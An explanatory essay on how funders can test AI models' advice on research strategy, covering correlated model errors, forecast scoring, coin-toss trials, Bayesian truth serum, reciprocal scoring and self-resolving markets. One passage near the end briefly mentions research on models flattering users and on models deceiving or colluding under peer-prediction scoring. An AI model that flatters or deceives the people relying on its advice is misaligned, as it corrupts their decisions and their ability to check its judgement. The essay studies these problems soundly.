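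A majority vote among models can do worse than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting got 84.3 percent of questions right, while the best one alone got 90.5 percent. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more errors in common.

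The pattern also appears in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini about 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The three would be worth 1.2 independent forecasters by Kohli's formula. The correlation probably exaggerates the problem, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two people who always say 50 percent would have perfectly correlated errors even if neither had any bias. But *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) also reports highly correlated forecasts from newer models, and recommends combining models whose errors complement each other.

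A diverse panel may improve the advice on a single choice, such as which field to enter, but that choice adds only one entry to the record, however many answers the panel gives.

### Forecasts that do resolve

A funder can add more entries to the record by splitting the advice into smaller claims. A recommendation to fund method A instead of method B might depend on computing costs halving in two years and on another team reproducing A's main result within 18 months. The funder writes down the model's probability for each claim and scores it at the claim's deadline. The funder can ask each new version of the model similar questions, so its first scores don't take years to arrive.

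An AI could realistically earn this part of a record. *The forecasting proficiency test* estimates that it takes around 100 separate questions to tell a consistently accurate forecaster from a lucky one. The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, needed nine months to collect enough questions. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* says that the best AI systems are now approaching skilled human forecasters on tournament questions.

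It is much less clear that skill at forecasting carries over to the whole recommendation. Suppose A is the better method if computing gets cheap and B is better if it doesn't, but the adviser also has to work out that this is the right way round. If it gets the forecast right with probability *a* and the second judgement right with probability *b*, and the two are independent, it recommends the better method with probability

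*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*),

because two mistakes cancel out. An adviser that is right about computing 80 percent of the time but guesses at the second judgement will be right about the method only 50 percent of the time. If *b* rises to 60 percent, the total rises to only 56 percent. The funder can score the forecast but may never be able to score the second judgement.

There is little evidence that the two skills go together. Forecasting may also be useful only over short periods. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock say the gains from better forecasting methods may be limited to the next one to five years.

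A bad forecasting record is more informative. In the example, an adviser that guesses about computing costs is also guessing about the method, however good its other judgement is. Forecasts can also reveal a bias that would affect the whole recommendation. Spiro's three models overestimated the chance that events would happen by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If an adviser had the same bias when judging projects, a funder who relied on it would expect too many to succeed.

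### Letting a coin decide whether to follow the model

A funder can also test the recommendation itself by leaving some decisions to chance. Staff first choose pairs of proposals that they rate as equal and can't both fund. The model says which it prefers, and the funder seals the answer along with the date and the model's version. A coin toss then decides which proposal gets the money. Years later, an evaluator compares the projects where the coin agreed with the model with those where it disagreed:

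benefit of following the model = E[*Y* | coin agreed] − E[*Y* | coin disagreed]

Here *Y* is the result the funder cares about. Chance makes the two groups comparable, as in a funding lottery. Every project in the comparison received money, so the benefit of funding can't make the advice look better than it is.

Suppose exactly one proposal in each pair would succeed, and the model picks it 60 percent of the time. Projects succeed 60 percent of the time when the coin selects the model's pick and 40 percent when it selects the other proposal, so the evaluator needs about 190 pairs to detect the difference. In a field where both proposals would fail in four out of five pairs, the success rates drop to 12 and 8 percent, and she needs about 1,760 pairs.

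Because the coin's result doesn't depend on anyone's advice, the same draws can test several models and a few outside experts, provided they all submit their answers before any results appear. Staff should not know which projects the model preferred, since they might give those more help.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) notes a similar requirement for prediction markets used to make decisions. The decision-maker has to give every option some chance of being chosen. Otherwise, traders' forecasts about an unpopular option would never be tested.

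The main weakness is that a coin toss is acceptable only for close calls. A model might be most useful when its advice differs sharply from the staff's view, but few funders would leave those decisions to chance, and no foundation will choose between entire fields by coin toss 190 times. No funder or laboratory appears to have published a log of AI advice on funding or strategy from 2025 or 2026 with the results. Anthropic's test is perhaps the closest, but it was retrospective and covered small research decisions.

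By the time such a log has results, the model that gave the advice will probably no longer be in use. An evaluator can still learn something about its successor by having both models advise on the same choices for a while. If the old model was right on 60 percent of choices between two options, and the new one agrees with it on 90 percent of them, the new one must be right on between 50 and 70 percent. That range is wide, and it gets wider if the models disagree more often.

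### Past decisions with the ending removed

Old decisions already have results, so an evaluator could give a model the original proposals, without anything written after the decision, and ask which it would have funded. The model's training data could still include the results, especially for famous cases such as Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

To estimate how common such leakage was, Spiro flagged questions as probably leaked if all three models were right and gave a probability above 95 percent or below 5 percent. He flagged 27 percent of the questions. Removing them worsened the models' Brier scores from 0.16–0.18 to 0.21–0.25. For comparison, always answering 50 percent would score 0.25. Some of the flagged questions were probably just easy, since human forecasters also scored slightly worse on the remaining ones. The filter therefore understates the models' skill, though keeping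 the flagged questions could greatly overstate it.

An evaluator can keep hindsight out of a test by using a model that was not trained on later events, but such a model is hard to get for questions of strategy. Testing advice on a choice made in 2016 would require a model trained on nothing written since then. A laboratory could train a modern design on old text alone, but good results from that model would not show that a funder's current model gives good advice.

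Past funding lotteries may offer a better test, because their proposals are often confidential and chance decided which ones received money. An evaluator could ask a model to rate the proposals and then check whether the winners it rated highly did better than the other winners. One round of the British Academy's lottery has hundreds of proposals, but they are for small grants in the humanities and social sciences, and the ability to choose between those may have little to do with choosing a direction for AI research.

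### Scores that need no answer

Some methods score a judgement by comparing it with other people's judgements, so they can give a result even when the question never resolves.

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a scoring method called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted, and accurate predictions earn points too. Someone who holds an opinion has reason to expect that others will underestimate how common it is, so answering honestly should earn more points. MIT's *bayesian truth serum* lists applications to chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts.

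The method can't show whether a unanimous group is right. Suppose 100 copies of a model all recommend field A, and each predicts that 80 percent will do so. Each copy gains ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22 because its answer was more common than predicted. If both parts of the score have equal weight, it also loses 0.22 because its prediction was too low. Every copy then scores zero, regardless of how good a choice field A is.

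Researchers have started applying related methods to language models. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses Prelec's score to discourage models from telling users what they want to hear. It acknowledges that honesty is the best strategy only in a large enough group, and that whoever runs the scoring can't know how large the group must be. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that a model does worse by deceiving on its own, but the proof does not cover models that collude. Copies of one model can produce the same wrong answer without colluding.

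Reciprocal scoring asks people to predict the forecasts of a separate group with a good track record. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested it on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for being close to the truth, another for being close to a panel of expert forecasters, and a third at random. On the main measure of accuracy, the first two groups did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.40), and both beat the third. On a second measure that used the full range of each forecast, the people who predicted the panel did slightly worse than those scored on the truth (*p* = 0.03).

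This is good evidence that people will work hard to predict an accurate panel. But the experts on that panel were competing for a prize based on the truth, which isn't possible when a question never resolves. Karger and colleagues recognise that people paid only to agree might all settle on a lazy guess. In their model, one forecaster known to work hard is enough to prevent this, as long as the others expect hard work to lead everyone to the same answer.

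Karger and colleagues also tried the method on questions that nobody could resolve. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many American deaths from COVID-19 each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams did not communicate, yet they ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But both had access to the same published models and news, so their agreement is not strong evidence that they were right. Their median forecast for deaths in 2020 without new policies was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. If the other team's median was near 280,000, a forecaster who predicted the actual number would have earned less than one who predicted 280,000.

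A forecaster may also hide an insight if she doubts the other team has it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, so that someone on each will probably find the same information. This works for an obscure article, but less well for an original argument about which research direction is best, which is what a funder most wants from an adviser.

The questions do avoid one common mistake, because Karger and colleagues asked forecasters to assume that each policy took effect immediately, with everything else the same. If a funder simply asked how much progress to expect in a field if it invests and if it doesn't, the difference would overstate the effect of its money, because learning that a funder invested is also a sign that the field looked promising.

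### A market that settles on its own last forecast

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market in which the last forecast takes the place of the truth. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. The last few people get a fixed fee, and everyone else earns

score = *r* ln(*q* / *q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*₀)),

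where *q*₀ is the forecast before theirs, *q* is their own, and *r* is the final one. The score is positive if they moved the forecast closer to the final one, in the sense this formula measures, and negative if they moved it further away.

Suppose the question is whether direction A will produce a useful result within 20 years. It won't, but every model except one makes the same mistake of rating it likely, and the final forecast is 80 percent. The table compares what each move earns in this market with what it would earn if scoring could wait 20 years for the answer.

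| Change in the forecast | Score using the final forecast | Score using the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 80% | +0.19 | −0.92 |
| From 50% to 20% | −0.64 | +0.47 |
| From 80% to 80% | 0 | 0 |
| From 80% to 20% | −0.83 | +1.39 |

The dissenter is right but loses points, and the next model earns 0.83 for moving the forecast from 20 percent back to 80. Repeating the existing forecast earns nothing, so the scoring doesn't reward copying, but it also doesn't correct an error that everyone shares.

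Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and that, given the truth, each person's private information is independent of the others'. Models trained on much of the same text are unlikely to meet the second condition.

Srinivasan and colleagues call for empirical tests of their market. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2019 market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which the organisers settled using the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market correctly predicted 75 percent of the results. But the traders had expected the organisers to settle it using the actual results, so its success doesn't show that a market can work when traders know there will never be any results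 to settle it.

### Consistency and reasons

A funder can also look for contradictions in a model's advice. Suppose the model gives a 70 percent chance that direction A will do better than direction B and, when asked separately, a 50 percent chance that B will do better than A. These add up to 120 percent, so at least one is too high by 10 points or more. Before acting on any recommendation, even one that will never resolve, a funder can run such checks.

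But consistent advice can be wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search reduced contradictions between the probability of an event and the probability of its opposite by 76 percent, but improved the Brier score by only 6.6 percent. The paper's own method improved both measures by more, so looking for contradictions can help forecasters. Still, a model that answered 50 percent to every yes-or-no question would have no contradictions of this kind.

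A funder can examine more when a recommendation comes with reasons. Suppose a model recommends direction A over direction B because two laboratories have reproduced A's main result. An expert can check whether they did, and the funder can ask the model again with that fact removed. If the model recommends A just as strongly, the replications probably didn't lead to the recommendation. If it switches to B, the funder knows which fact the choice depends on and can pay for a third replication before committing the money.
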